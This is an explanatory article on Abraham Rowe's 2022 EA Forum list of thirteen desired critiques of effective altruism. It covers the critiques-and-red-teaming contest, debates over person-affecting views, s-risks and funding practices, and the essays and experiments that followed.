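# Abraham Rowe's "Critiques of EA that I want to read": the thirteen prompts and what came of them

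## What is the list, and why was it written?

*Critiques of EA that I want to read* is a list of thirteen criticisms of effective altruism that Abraham Rowe, then chief operating officer of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022. Each is a prompt, made up of a claim and a few supporting bullet points, that Rowe hoped somebody else would turn into an essay. A contest for such essays had opened on the Forum eighteen days earlier.

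Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Most of its effort goes into global health and development, animal welfare, preventing global catastrophes and growing the movement itself. The movement includes charity evaluators such as GiveWell, research groups, and grantmakers, the people and organisations that decide which projects receive a funder's money.

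Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It often leads people to work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If far more people could live in the future than are alive now, preventing extinction makes a very large number of good lives possible. Rowe mostly uses "longtermist" for people and projects that work on such risks.

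Red teaming began in the United States military. According to the EA Forum's *Red teaming* page, officers pitted an attacking "red team", playing the enemy, against a defending "blue team" to find weaknesses before a real enemy did. Information security and intelligence analysis later borrowed the term. Among effective altruists, it means looking for errors in views that are popular or prestigious in their own community. A red-teamer makes the strongest reasonable case against a plan or belief, but need not think it is wrong.

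### The contest

People had been criticising effective altruism for years by then. The reading list on the EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruism* page goes back to an essay Ben Kuhn published in 2013. The contest's three organisers thought good criticism was still in short supply. They were Lizka Vaintrob, content specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, who worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving.

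Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad explained in *Announcing a contest* (1 June 2022) that checking other people's facts earns little recognition. Charities also lack the signal that profit gives companies, since an unprofitable company eventually fails but a charity can keep raising money without achieving much. Many of the movement's ideas, especially the longtermist ones, were recent and untested. The organisers also feared that as the movement grew, its members would come to defer to others rather than question them.

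They set aside $100,000 for prizes: $20,000 for a winner, $5,000 for a runner-up and $1,000 for an honourable mention. They might add another $100,000 for a piece likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement. Anyone who referred a winning piece whose author had not entered would receive 5% of the award. Entrants had until 1 September 2022, could stay anonymous, and needed no connection with effective altruism.

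The prize money came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) lists $100,000 for the contest among the grants of the fund's regranting programme. Under that programme, the fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It approved their recommendations by default, usually within 72 hours, after screening them for conflicts of interest and possible harm. Rowe mentions the programme in his prompt on ways of distributing money, as a good but limited exception to the movement's reliance on a few decision-makers.

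Judges were to ask how far a piece had made them "change my mind about something important". Becoming much more or much less confident counted as a change of mind. The organisers also named seven virtues that they would look for, without expecting any entry to have them all:

- critical: the author questions some part of the movement's theory or practice
- important: the issue matters for the movement's ability to do good
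- constructive and action-relevant: the author recommends a specific, realistic change where possible
- transparent and legible: readers can see how confident the author is, and why, and can easily argue back
- aware: the author has looked for existing replies to the argument
- novel: the argument is new, or the author presents a familiar one in a new way
- focused: the author takes on a small number of arguments and targets

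When Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad floated the contest on 25 March in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), they listed only four criteria: work should be critical, important, novel and constructive. A commenter with the user name Ardenlk pointed out that requiring entries to be critical created a bad incentive. Someone who began an essay unsure whether a principle of effective altruism mattered would have a reason to conclude that it should go. Moorhouse agreed that the contest should reward the process and leave the conclusion open, and in June the organisers said explicitly that an entrant could check a claim, find it sound and still win. Another commenter, Rose Hadshar, worried that requiring novelty would discourage people from reassessing old work, and by June novelty was "not always necessary".

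Ten further judges joined the three organisers. Some worked at institutions that a critic might well target. One was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and another was head of community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism. At least two people would read every entry, no judge had a veto, and judges with a conflict of interest would stand aside. These are sensible rules for fair judging, but they do less to help a critic who worries about a future job or grant. One of Rowe's prompts was about that worry.

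### What was there to criticise?

The organisers suggested formats for entries, from fact-checking to adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to pin down where they disagree. They declined to suggest topics, saying that any list would leave things out. Instead they pointed to Monrad's four categories of critiques of effective altruism. Normative and moral questions cover claims about what is valuable and what people ought to do. Empirical questions cover beliefs about facts and about how change comes about. Institutions and organisations covers matters such as hiring, strategy and the openness of funders, and social norms and practices covers how members deal with each other and with outsiders.

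A would-be critic could learn from this which kinds of criticism exist, but not much about which ones were worth a summer's work. *Resource for criticisms and red teaming* (Vaintrob and Moorhouse, 2022), a companion post published the same day, offered some help by linking to a list of topics from Training for Good, which ran a programme called the Red Team Challenge. The programme taught people to red-team and then put them in teams of two to four to take on a particular claim. Training for Good had also asked the Forum's users for ideas in *$100 bounty for the best ideas to red team*, offering $100 for the best suggestion and $50 each for the next two. The replies ranged from the claim that this is the most important century to the question of whether a contest for critiques was a good idea.

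Training for Good already had a list, *Red Teaming Topics*, but it was of a different kind from Rowe's. It has eight headings, and most of the entries under them name a document or a stated position for a team to test: GiveWell's reasons for recommending a particular charity, a report on charter cities, or any single chapter of Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. This gave teams a text to start from, but it offered little to someone whose complaint concerned things nobody had written down, such as how funders treat the charities they support or which views make a member feel out of place. Rowe's list is strongest on those complaints. It also states the criticisms themselves, whereas Training for Good mostly named things to criticize.

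### Rowe and his post

Rowe had spent about six years working in and around effective altruist organisations. He founded Utility Farm in 2016, and in 2019 it merged with Wild-Animal Suffering Research to form Wild Animal Initiative, a charity for the welfare of wild animals. He had also run corporate campaigns at the charity Mercy For Animals. He was Wild Animal Initiative's executive director until that July. Rowe (2019) wrote in *Wild Animal Initiative is hiring an Executive Director* that building an academic field had become the central task, and that he thought somebody else would be better placed to lead it.

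Rowe was chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities from 2020 to 2024, according to his Forum profile. The organisation does research meant to improve the decisions of funders and others in the movement, on subjects that include farmed animals, global health and existential risk. It also runs a regular survey of effective altruists. In November 2021, its staff list put Rowe in charge of operations, finance, human resources, communications and fundraising. Rethink Priorities said at the time that it was short of funds and looked to institutions including Open Philanthropy and EA Funds for support. It grew from about 15 staff at the start of 2021 to about 40 in March 2022, according to a hiring post it published that month.

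Rowe therefore knew grantmakers from the applicant's side, and the list seems to reflect his job and his past. Several prompts concern dealings between funders and charities, and one concerns insects, fish and wild animals. His job also explains the note at the top of the post, which says that he is writing in a personal capacity and does not represent his employer's views. Even so, he reports further down that he removed a handful of items because a hostile reception could harm him or his employer.

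Rowe explained that he would have liked to write some of the critiques himself but had no time. He offered brief feedback, or bullet points with his own thoughts, to anyone who took one on, and he asked readers to add the critiques they wanted to see. He warned that in many cases he would not necessarily agree with the result, but he wanted the community to have the discussion, which he had not seen happen.

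Despite that warning, the list reflects some of Rowe's own views. Many of the bullets begin with "I think", and a good number rest on what he had seen at work. Others are more tentative, such as the prompt about grantmakers hiring away researchers, whose heading ends with the question "is this good?" The prompts also vary in detail. The one on funding suggests four alternatives to try, while the one on enjoyable work offers only a suspicion and some personal experience. Rowe gave little other evidence, which is reasonable for essays that do not exist yet, but this left nearly all the checking to whoever took up a prompt. The list only partly fits the contest's standards, since it is critical and often constructive but, with thirteen targets, far from focused.

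Rowe did not sort his prompts. Under Monrad's four categories they fall roughly as follows, with each prompt's place in the original order in brackets:

- Normative and moral questions: somebody should defend person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person or people (1); the movement sidelines longtermist work on suffering, including s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (9); it takes for granted that ethics should be logically consistent (10).
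- Empirical questions: the movement neglects to influence organisations outside it (3); effective animal advocacy mostly neglects the most important animals (13).
- Institutions and organisations: the movement is poorly equipped for change that takes a long time (5); other ways of distributing funding are probably better, and too few people have explored them (6); funders often make a charity harder to run than it has to be (7); "room for more funding", the amount an organisation could use at a stated level of cost-effectiveness, makes little sense in many of the contexts where people use it (8); grantmakers drain other organisations of talent (12).
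- Social norms and practices: it is getting socially harder to be a non-longtermist in the movement (2); members should be more suspicious of the fact that they all find their work interesting (4); people have good reason to fear criticising the movement's leaders and norms (11).

Some of the prompts could be grouped differently. The ninth, for instance, is as much about what grantmakers support as about what matters morally. None of the thirteen is specifically about AI, although Training for Good's list had a heading for AI safety. Rowe comes closest in the ninth, where he raises the possibility that large numbers of digital minds will suffer.

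The post was popular. Its score was +464 on both 7 January and 12 June 2026, and on the later date no other post on Rowe's profile had more than +317. The announcement of the contest reached +276. These scores are sums of weighted votes, so they don't equal the number of voters. They also don't show which of the thirteen prompts readers liked, or whether readers agreed with any of them.

Readers also added their own suggestions, at Rowe's invitation. Erin Braid, in a comment that reached a score of +152, asked for rigorous versions of leftist critiques, in terms that effective altruists could engage with. Rowe replied the same day with several ideas that he did not endorse but thought worth exploring, including that counting dollars per life saved misses important dimensions of welfare. He added that much of the left is not very utilitarian, so it was hard to know how seriously the community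 would take such critiques unless utilitarianism itself was up for debate.

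## What did the prompts on ethics, longtermism and digital minds ask, and what was written in answer?

### Person-affecting views

Rowe's first prompt asks for a defence of person-affecting views, which usually combine two claims. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* distinguishes them. The first is that one outcome can be better or worse for a person than another only if that person exists in both. The second is that one outcome can be better or worse overall than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. Together they imply that creating a happy person does not make the world better, since that person would have lost nothing by never existing. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not bad for anyone.

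Rowe thought that many people find this compelling, but that the movement "pretty much universally" dismissed the views built on it. A convincing version would probably change a fair amount of longtermist prioritisation. But he would have bet against the community changing course, and he said in the comments that he wasn't sure anyone could produce a convincing version.

The best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. Most of the people who would live on a ruined planet would never have existed if earlier generations had protected it, so on a strict person-affecting view the ruin harms none of them. Jack Malde, who criticised the prompt most persistently in the comments, raised this problem and added a second case. Most people would refuse to create a person certain to have a dreadful life, which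 is hard to explain if existing can't be worse for a person than not existing. Many defenders reply with an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, recommended a theory of this kind by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, and suspected that effective altruists had overlooked such work partly because it is technical.

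David Reinstein objected to the word "universally", saying that he was sympathetic to these views himself and that people had not been dismissive when he presented them. Rowe replied that he had meant the movement's funders, and conceded that the word was probably too strong even for them.

### Does existential-risk work survive a person-affecting view?

Malde also doubted that a convincing version would change much. He pointed out that people had already justified work on existential risk solely by its benefits to those alive today.

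To see how far this reply holds, suppose a $1 billion project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If a trillion future lives count as well, it saves another 100 million. The cost per life saved is $1,250 if only present people count, and about $10 if future people do too.

Eli Lifland, who entered the contest with an essay on this question, put the cost of saving a life through global health charities at $4,500. By that standard the project is a good buy on either view, and Malde is right. But Lifland compared existential-risk work with other options too, leaving future people out of the count:

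| Type of work | Lifland's rough cost per human life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general (a proposed fund's target) | $125 to $1,250 |
| Existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Existential risk from biology | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

Lifland concluded that the options were about equally cost-effective, by which he meant within a factor of 10 to 100. Someone who prioritises existential risk far above everything else therefore probably has to care about future people. His inputs are very uncertain. For AI, he took Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk and assumed that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. The contest's judges gave him an honourable mention but thought he had argued too strongly for such uncertain numbers.

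In a reply that strengthens Lifland's case, a commenter expected spending on existential risk to reach tens of billions of dollars over the coming decades, with returns perhaps 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. If the project in the example became 100 times more expensive, it would cost $125,000 per present life, which is far worse value than global health work. Counting future lives, it would still cost only about $1,000 per life. So Malde's reply shows that some of this work would remain worthwhile on a person-affecting view, but not that it would keep its priority, which was Rowe's point.

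The example also assumes that extinction is bad because it kills everyone, which is the reason most people would give. St Jules argued that on asymmetric views, especially those that count animals, human extinction might be relatively unimportant, or even good because it would prevent future suffering. He thought the focus of AI safety work would probably shift as well, though he said he was no expert. Malde had heard this claim before but had never seen anyone explain it. He understood AI safety as aligning AI with human interests, which seemed to him worth doing on any ethical view. The only exception he could think of was if human interests were themselves flawed, for instance if people didn't care about animals or artificial minds.

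Most of the disagreement is about that exception. St Jules answered with research agendas from the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, two groups that work on preventing extreme suffering. The groups' concerns include conflict between AI systems and deliberate harm by powerful agents. An AI that serves its owners faithfully could still take part in either. So population ethics affects which AI failures to prevent first, even if nearly every view favours preventing some of them.

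### Gloor's answer

Lukas Gloor wrote the most ambitious defence of person-affecting views. He had commented under Rowe's post on 26 June 2022 that he was already working on the piece, and that it would criticise longtermism only weakly, by finding some of its claims overstated. The piece won one of the contest's top prizes.

Gloor calls his framework "population ethics without axiology". Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. An axiology is a theory of what is valuable in itself, and philosophers usually look for one before asking what people should do. Gloor denies that there is an objective axiology. He argues that things are good because they matter to somebody's interests or goals. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which meeting a person's interests is good if that person exists, just as keeping a promise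 is good if you have made one.

This gives fairly clear guidance when it is settled who will exist, since we can help people by advancing their interests, but not when our choices decide who exists. Existing people want certain things from the future, possible people would want other things, and possible people would disagree among themselves. One might accept a serious risk of misery for the chance of a happy life, while another would rather never exist than run that risk. Gloor thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to add up these preferences.

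He then divides morality into two parts. One of them, minimal morality, is the rule "don't be a jerk", and it binds everyone. To work out how it applies to possible people, Gloor imagines a court in which they can bring complaints against whoever created them. They could fairly complain if their creators made minds that regret being born, or gave them poor circumstances when better ones were easy to provide, but they couldn't complain about not being created.

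Ambitious morality is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can, and each of them has to choose what to aim for. Gloor compares it to wanting to be as fit as possible. A sprinter and a marathon runner are both very fit, and neither has misunderstood what fitness is. Similarly, one altruist may concentrate on people who exist or are sure to exist, another on creating happy lives, and a third on preventing miserable ones. All of them must still not break minimal morality. An altruist who wants more happy lives can't turn an existing paradise into a larger and less happy society against its inhabitants' wishes, but may prefer the larger population when settling an empty galaxy.

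On Gloor's account, people with person-affecting views choose to focus their altruism on existing people and follow only minimal morality toward new ones. They never set out to answer what is best for new people, which is the question critics say these views answer badly.

Gloor thinks that all but the strongest forms of longtermism still hold under plausible assumptions, but that the gap between longtermism and other views narrows. In his view, how far longtermism applies depends partly on how much existing people care about the long-run future. He advises longtermists to describe the future they want and invite others to share the aim, without implying that anyone who declines has made a philosophical mistake.

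The judges praised Gloor's ambitious rethinking of the field for making room for strong intuitions and relieving people of "overwhelming moral pressure to optimize". They also found it very abstract and at times speculative, and wanted more on whether the framing would help people relate to the movement's ideas. Gloor conceded he had no satisfying answer to the non-identity problem and that the scope of minimal morality was fuzzy. When a commenter argued that most of what he had written was compatible with having an axiology, he agreed that "without an *objective* axiology" would have been more accurate.

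Rowe had asked for a strong defence of person-affecting views or for a version that dealt with the standard objections. Gloor wrote something close to the second, but he considers the opposing view just as defensible, which is a large concession for anyone who thinks person-affecting views are true.

### Plant's critiques and the later debate

The philosopher Michael Plant was already working on the subject too. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) criticises an earlier argument of his, based on the view that only those who will exist whatever we choose matter morally. Since almost any action soon changes which individuals are born, that view favours helping long-lived creatures that exist now, such as humans and dogs, but not chickens or ants.

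In the comments, four days after Rowe's post, Plant announced three critiques of longtermism. In one, he would defend person-affecting views; he had given a talk on this a couple of weeks earlier. In another, he would ask whether anyone can foreseeably and significantly influence the long term. In the third, he would justify splitting resources between moral outlooks, which he described as an argument against being *only* a longtermist.

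The third bears on Malde's toughest challenge. Malde pointed out that if you weigh moral theories by how likely you think they are, even a small credence in the total view, which counts future happy lives in full, can determine what you do. In the example above, someone only 1% confident in that view would credit the project with a million expected future lives, more than the 800,000 present ones. St Jules replied that there may be no fact about how to compare value across theories. He added that the same method would let even more extreme theories outweigh the total view.

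*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), which won an honourable mention in the contest, proposed an alternative. It describes a negotiation between agents who each represent a moral theory and receive a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in it. Its peer-reviewed successor, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), starts with a donor who is torn between deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home, and who would naturally split the money.

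Simple splitting can go badly wrong, however. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to the total view and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people. Half the money would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories imply that buying malaria nets is better than achieving nothing, so Kaczmarek and colleagues have the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on nets. By default, a donor with 1% credence in the total view would let its representative direct about 1% of the budget. That representative might gain more say over extinction by conceding choices that matter less on the total view.

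Plant returned to person-affecting intuitions in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), a review of MacAskill's book on longtermism. He argued that if adding a person to the world is neutral, the case for preventing extinction so that many happy generations can exist is much weaker. When a critic said that he had misrepresented MacAskill, Plant replied that the intuition weakens the case for longtermism and that he had never claimed it eliminates the case.

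Other philosophers have tried to rule out person-affecting views altogether. *A non identity dilemma for person affecting views* presents an argument meant to be general, because most earlier objections targeted particular theories and did not apply to new variants. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, uses imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. It is unclear whether such a division creates an extra person, and Thornley argues that person-affecting views therefore face versions of the problems they were supposed to avoid, unless they lose much of what made them person-affecting.

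Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* concludes that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has severe theoretical drawbacks, so critics would do better to dispute its empirical claims. Plant's second critique does this by questioning whether anyone can predictably shape the far future. The debate over person-affecting views was still open in 2025 and 2026, and Rowe's complaint that people had dismissed these views applies much less to academic philosophy than it did to the movement's funders.

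### Being a non-longtermist

In the next prompt, Rowe observed that when members said the movement was becoming more longtermist, others pointed to rising grants for global health. He thought this didn't address the complaint. Leaders and community builders concentrated on longtermism, most of the "energy" was there, and newcomers with other interests tended to drift towards it. All this could make it socially harder to stay a non-longtermist, however much money went to global health.

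Michael Wiebe objected that the two camps were less separate than this suggests. He quoted MacAskill saying that even "the most hardcore longtermists" valued work such as reducing lead exposure. Rowe took the remark to mean that longtermists also care about the near term, which is a strained reading, since MacAskill had placed lead reduction in a "broad longtermist area". But Rowe also made the point that leaders can approve of lead reduction while a member who doubts longtermism still feels out of place, and that point holds. He added that the pressure might even be good, given how neglected longtermist problems are.

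The best evidence under the post was a first Forum comment from RuHats, who had discovered effective altruism around 2011 and returned about a year before the list appeared. RuHats had wanted to question an article that judged climate change almost entirely by whether it was an existential risk, but kept quiet for fear of being "shot down". This is one person's experience, and people who keep quiet are hard to count, but RuHats's colleagues and friends had reported similar feelings.

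None of the contest's published winners was about this. The closest was an essay on disillusionment with effective altruism, which advised members to keep up ties outside the movement and to notice where they disagree with it.

### Suffering and digital minds

Rowe found it odd that the movement paid so little attention to s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering, when many of its members expected a large share of future minds to be digital. One leader he cited put the chance of this at about 80%. If so, it is reasonable to take seriously the possibility that vast numbers of those minds will suffer. Yet only a few organisations did, and he saw little sign that major grantmakers were concerned. He blamed the subject's association with strong negative utilitarianism, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. He argued that people who weigh the two equally should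 also worry, because that much suffering would be terrible on either view.

Hardly anybody disagreed. A commenter called evelynciara, who described herself as a regular utilitarian, had concluded that s-risks were important and neglected, and her comment reached +87. Malde came closest to objecting when he defended AI safety by saying that AI is itself a significant s-risk. If that is right, some of the work the movement already funded may reduce s-risks without being described as s-risk work. How much it reduces them depends on which AI failures it prevents.

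*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy Reese Anthis, 2022), published eleven days after the list, cites it for the phrase "weirdly sidelined". The link is in a passage on terminology, and the essay does not build on Rowe's argument. Anthis says the contest was one reason he wrote the essay, but that he had already committed to a book chapter on the topic.

Anthis distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, from quality risks, which affect how good their lives will be. Extinction is a population risk and s-risks are quality risks. Preventing extinction deserves priority only if a future in which humanity survives and spreads through space would be very good on balance, and Anthis thought longtermists had mostly assumed this. In the example, the trillion future lives count in the project's favour only if they are worth living, and would count against it if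 most of them were miserable.

The essay lists arguments on both sides. Humanity has reduced violence and poverty, and people generally try to do good. But people also built factory farming, and a future power might threaten to torture simulated minds to get its way. Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are intuitions, and he says to take them with "golf balls of salt". He recommends moving some resources from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future, for instance through research on digital minds.

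Anthis also rejects the common fallback that humanity should survive now and decide later whether its future is worth having. This works only if our descendants will choose well, which is what is in dispute. He is less convincing on how far others had neglected the question. He guessed that more than 90% of the longtermists he had raised it with had never considered it. Oliver Sourbut, also relying on his own acquaintances, replied that perhaps 70% of the AI risk researchers he had talked to were somewhat familiar with it.

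Digital minds have since become a practical concern for at least one leading AI company. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025, and that August it let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. This work is very different from work on s-risks, which concern enormous numbers of future minds, and a funder could support it while still ignoring s-risks.

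### Does ethics have to be consistent?

Rowe's tenth prompt questions whether ethics must be consistent. Effective altruists often argue by showing that someone's moral judgments conflict and asking which one they will give up. Rowe saw no especially good reason to assume consistency, and suggested that the demand for it might come from something like the structure of human language. The question matters more for effective altruists than for most philosophers because effective altruists act on strange cases, such as interventions with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If consistency did turn out to be important, the community would still have a problem, since many of its decisions didn't look very consistent to Rowe.

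He thought the problem was worse for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A commenter called antimonyanthony replied that realism is instead a reason to expect consistency, since a moral truth, if there is one, should at least not contradict itself. Rowe answered that morality might follow consistent rules and our logic, consistent rules and some other logic, or no consistent rules, and that two of these three possibilities would be a problem. That count doesn't show how likely each possibility is. Antimonyanthony compared this to decision theory, the study of rational choice, where one can be unsure which theory is correct and still expect the correct one to be self-consistent. Rowe then said that his intuitions on this shouldn't carry much weight, as his spouse had made the same objection to a draft.

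None of the contest's published winners answered the prompt directly, but Gloor's essay contains part of an answer. Under minimal morality, creating a perfect life and creating a merely good one are both neutral, even though the perfect life is better. Philosophers usually count this against a theory. Gloor thinks it is acceptable in a rule that was not meant to rank every outcome, and he defends person-affecting views in the same way.

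Critics often object that a theory is inconsistent because it is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off for certain. St Jules argued that this objection also applies to the total view when its followers simply maximise expected value and there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have.

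## What did the prompts on funding, careers and animals ask, and what was written in answer?

The eight prompts about how the movement uses its money and people led to less writing than the philosophical ones. Only one of the later posts that link to Rowe's list is devoted to any of the eight. That post, from January 2024, is a short critique of how effective altruists deal with outsiders. Some of the other seven prompts drew good replies in the comments, and people later started projects that resemble what Rowe had asked for, though without citing him.

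In July 2022 a commenter, Saulius, suggested that some of these criticisms would be more useful framed as opportunities. For example, "Alternative models are under-explored" could become "we should explore alternative models". That might prompt somebody to start something, whereas criticism tends to make people defend what they have already done. Rowe agreed entirely.

### Who decides where the money goes

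Rowe wrote that many effective altruists believe groups make better decisions than individuals, yet a small number of individuals decide on the movement's grants. One alternative he described was to divide the money in EA Funds, a set of funds for different causes, by how many people give to each cause or by how donors as a whole would weigh the causes, so that the split would reflect the community's priorities and not its wealth. He also wanted large groups of donors to try deciding by consensus, which he expected to improve the average grant but block some very unusual good ones.

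Denis Drescher replied with a case for impact markets. In such a market, investors pay for a project at the start, and after a year or two a "retroactive funder" rewards both the investors and the project if it succeeded. The funder only has to decide what counts as success, while investors who know the people or the field compete to predict who will achieve it. Drescher had a stake in the idea because he had co-founded Good Exchange, which was building such a market with money from the FTX regranting programme.

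Rowe ran his own experiment two years later. *Announcing Equal Hands* (Rowe, 2024) invited people to pledge at least $25 a month and vote on how to split the total between causes. Each person got one vote, however much they gave. In his example, donor A gives $500 and votes to give half to global catastrophic risks and half to animal welfare. Donor B gives $50 and votes for catastrophic risks alone, and donor C gives $100 and votes for global health alone.

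| Cause | If each donor simply followed their own vote | Under Equal Hands |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | $300 | $325 |
| Animal welfare | $250 | $108.33 |
| Global health | $100 | $216.67 |

A commenter called Larks liked the experiment but thought the argument for it weak. Larks argued that if a small donor knows something a large donor doesn't, the small donor can write an article or the large donor can hire them as a consultant, whereas an equal vote gives an expert no more say than anybody else. Larks also found it very implausible that wealth is unrelated to having accurate views, since intelligence and education help with both. Rowe replied that he had dealt with 15 or so donors of more than $1 million. He estimated that about a third had inherited their money or got it from a family business, and that another fifth had worked hard but been extremely lucky.

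The best reply came from another commenter, Jason. He doubted that someone earning $250,000 a year deserved five times the weight of someone earning $50,000. Even if they did, he argued, it wouldn't follow that someone earning $1.25 million deserved five times the weight of the person earning $250,000. He also argued that because the richest donors already control most of the money, it can make sense to count people equally when dividing the small part that remains. This doesn't answer Larks's point about expertise, though Rowe did set up a chat channel where donors could explain their votes.

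In the first two months, 22 donors gave $7,495, and running the scheme took Rowe about 45 minutes a month. Animal welfare received $3,133, but would have received about $4,796 if each donor's money had followed that donor's own votes. Catastrophic risks received $2,094 instead of about $574. Donors who favoured animals tended to give the most, while those worried about catastrophes were more numerous and often gave the minimum. The scheme therefore moved money away from animal welfare, the cause Rowe has spent much of his career on. He acknowledged that the donors who would add most to the pool have the least reason to join it, because they give up the most control.

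The Forum has held larger votes. According to EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, users pay into a shared fund and rank the candidate charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism matches the first $5,000. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) reports 485 voters. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports 314 voters and 44 donors, with about $15,200 shared among three winners. Manifund, which Drescher had mentioned in 2022 as a similar impact market, has since run EA Community Choice. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant says they care very little about a charity's "theory of change" and prefer a concise story with a concrete fact or two, which is reasonable but hard for an applicant to guess.

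These amounts are tiny compared with what the big funders give. In the August *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced it was raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. That is roughly 65,000 times what the 2025 voters shared out. People have tried more ways of distributing money since Rowe complained, but most of it is still distributed the same way.

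### When each funder waits for the other

Rowe thought effective altruist funders were vastly better than other funders, but still harder to deal with than they need to be. He complained that they play "5d chess" with each other, each trying to avoid paying for something that another funder would have paid for anyway, which leaves the charity with too little.

Suppose a project needs $200,000 and two funders each think it worth the full amount. Each would rather the other paid, so that it can spend its own money on the next project on its list. Each guesses that the other will cover 70% of the cost, and so offers $60,000. The project receives $120,000 and is $80,000 short, although either funder would have paid for all of it if the other hadn't existed.

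A grantmaker who posts as calebp doubted this happened much, at least between EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and FTX, which in his experience tried to be open with each other. Rowe replied by describing two cases at organisations he had worked with. Several funders had said they wanted the whole project funded but expected somebody else to pay, so they gave part of the money or none, and the organisation had to make a new request. He didn't think the funders had done this on purpose, and he granted that two cases might be chance. Somebody at another organisation had since written to him that the point seemed right.

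Two cases can't show how common the problem is. But calebp's impression isn't strong evidence against it, because a funder that rejects a project expecting others to fund it may never learn that no one did.

Rowe suggested that funders think less about what other funders are doing. In the example, both would then pay in full, and the project would have $200,000 too much. Telling each other what they intend to give would work better, and calebp said they preferred to do that anyway. Drescher had once faced the problem with an anonymous donor he couldn't talk to. He gave half of what he had budgeted, reasoning that the other donor might think of the same rule. If both funders in the example had budgeted $200,000, this would fill the gap exactly, but with smaller budgets the project would still be short.

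The two also disagreed about who gets funded. Rowe believed that many grants depended on knowing the funders and speaking the movement's language, which shut out newcomers. calebp replied that relationships rarely made the difference, and that he could think of many well-connected people whom funders had turned down. He thought outsiders were more likely to fail because they inflated their achievements, as other funders might expect them to. Rowe then described a promising project from outside the movement that a funder had rejected. He pitched it to the funder personally, and the funder changed its mind. He presented this as an example of why vocabulary matters, though he allowed that the funder may have trusted his judgement. It seems to me better evidence that relationships matter, which calebp had played down.

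Rowe and calebp were closer to agreement on the length of grants. Like Rowe, calebp had heard from charities that they didn't know how long their funding would last. He said that funders mostly paid for the period an applicant asked for and expected a new application afterwards, and he invited better ideas. Rowe accepted that funders can have good reasons not to commit for long.

### Four meanings of "room for more funding"

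It makes sense to ask a charity that hands out malaria nets how much more money it could spend equally well. Rowe complained that people also ask this of research and community-building groups, which answer it in different ways. He listed four things the groups might mean by their answers.

Suppose a research group spends $1 million a year and has $400,000 in the bank. It could imagine spending $1.8 million next year and $7.2 million over three years, and it has a sensible two-year plan that costs $3 million.

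| What the group takes the question to mean | Cost | Room for more funding, after using the $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping going for another year at the current level | $1 million | $600,000 |
| What it could imagine spending over the next year | $1.8 million | $1.4 million |
| What a reasonable strategic plan would cost | $3 million | $2.6 million |
| What it could imagine spending over three years | $7.2 million | $6.8 million |

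All four answers are true, and the largest is more than 11 times the smallest. If the group also wants to end the year with six months' spending in reserve, the first answer rises from $600,000 to $1.1 million. A funder comparing this group with another that understood the question differently could easily misjudge which one was short of money.

Stating the period would remove much of the confusion, but none of these figures measures how much good the last dollar would do, which was the point of the original question. The second million might pay for researchers as good as the current ones, or for a project the group thought of only because someone offered the money.

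Hardly anyone under the post discussed this prompt, but Fischer, Waldhorn and Rowe (2024) later gave the kind of answer it calls for. In *Help fund insect welfare science*, they launched the Arthropoda Foundation, a fund for research on the welfare of insects and related animals. When a commenter asked how much more money the fund could use, the reply was that it could easily grant about $100,000 a year for the next couple of years, and two or three times that as the field grew. A master's student in the United States often costs less than $35,000 a year. A donor can learn from this how much the fund could use, when, and what a gift would buy.

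Rowe reasoned in the same way about a much larger sum when he considered whether an extra $100 million should go to animal welfare or global health. He doubted that work on animals could absorb so much at once, since it would roughly double the movement's spending on animals. But he thought that after several years of building capacity, animal welfare would make better use of the money.

### Talent, and work that people enjoy

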